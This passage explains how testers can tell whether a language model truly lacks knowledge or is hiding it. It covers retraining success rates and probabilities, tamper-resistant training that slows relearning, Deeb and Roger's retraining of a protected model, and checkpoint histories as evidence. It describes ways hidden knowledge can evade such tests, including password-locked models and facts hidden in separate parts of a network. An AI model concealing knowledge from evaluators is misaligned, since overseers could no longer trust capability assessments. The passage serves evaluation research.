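The first test hardly separates the two cases, so related knowledge alone can't settle the question. The other tests are more useful, but mainly when they recover some of the missing knowledge. Every entry for hidden knowledge has exceptions, so a model that fails to improve could lack the knowledge or could be hiding it in a way that the test doesn't undo.

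Suppose a tester thinks the knowledge is equally likely to be hidden or absent, and that retraining never restores absent knowledge. If retraining recovers hidden knowledge 90 per cent of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the knowledge is hidden from 50 to about 9 per cent. If retraining works only 60 per cent of the time for the way the knowledge is hidden, a failure lowers the probability to about 29 per cent. The tester can measure the success rate on password-locked or unlearned models, but the rate may not apply to a new model, where knowledge may be hidden differently.

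Slow relearning doesn't show that the knowledge is absent either. Some training methods are designed to make later fine-tuning difficult, and a model trained this way could relearn as slowly as a filtered model while still containing the information. Deeb and Roger tested a model whose developers had tried to protect it like this. When they searched more extensively for training settings, retraining raised its accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who had stopped earlier might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

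They also describe a kind of hiding that their test would probably miss. If a model hid each fact in a separate part of its network, uncovering the facts in *T* might not uncover those in *V*. None of the unlearning methods they tried seems to work this way, but the possibility is one reason they give for not treating a low recovery rate as a guarantee that the knowledge is absent.

The training record can provide evidence of absence that the finished model can't. A developer can document which texts it removed, and outsiders can check samples of what remained. EleutherAI has published copies of its models saved during training, including 101 from the main stage for some versions. If a model's score on a subject rose during training and later collapsed, suppression is a plausible explanation. The model probably never learned the subject if its score stayed at chance in every saved copy, including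 those from before anyone had a reason to suppress anything.
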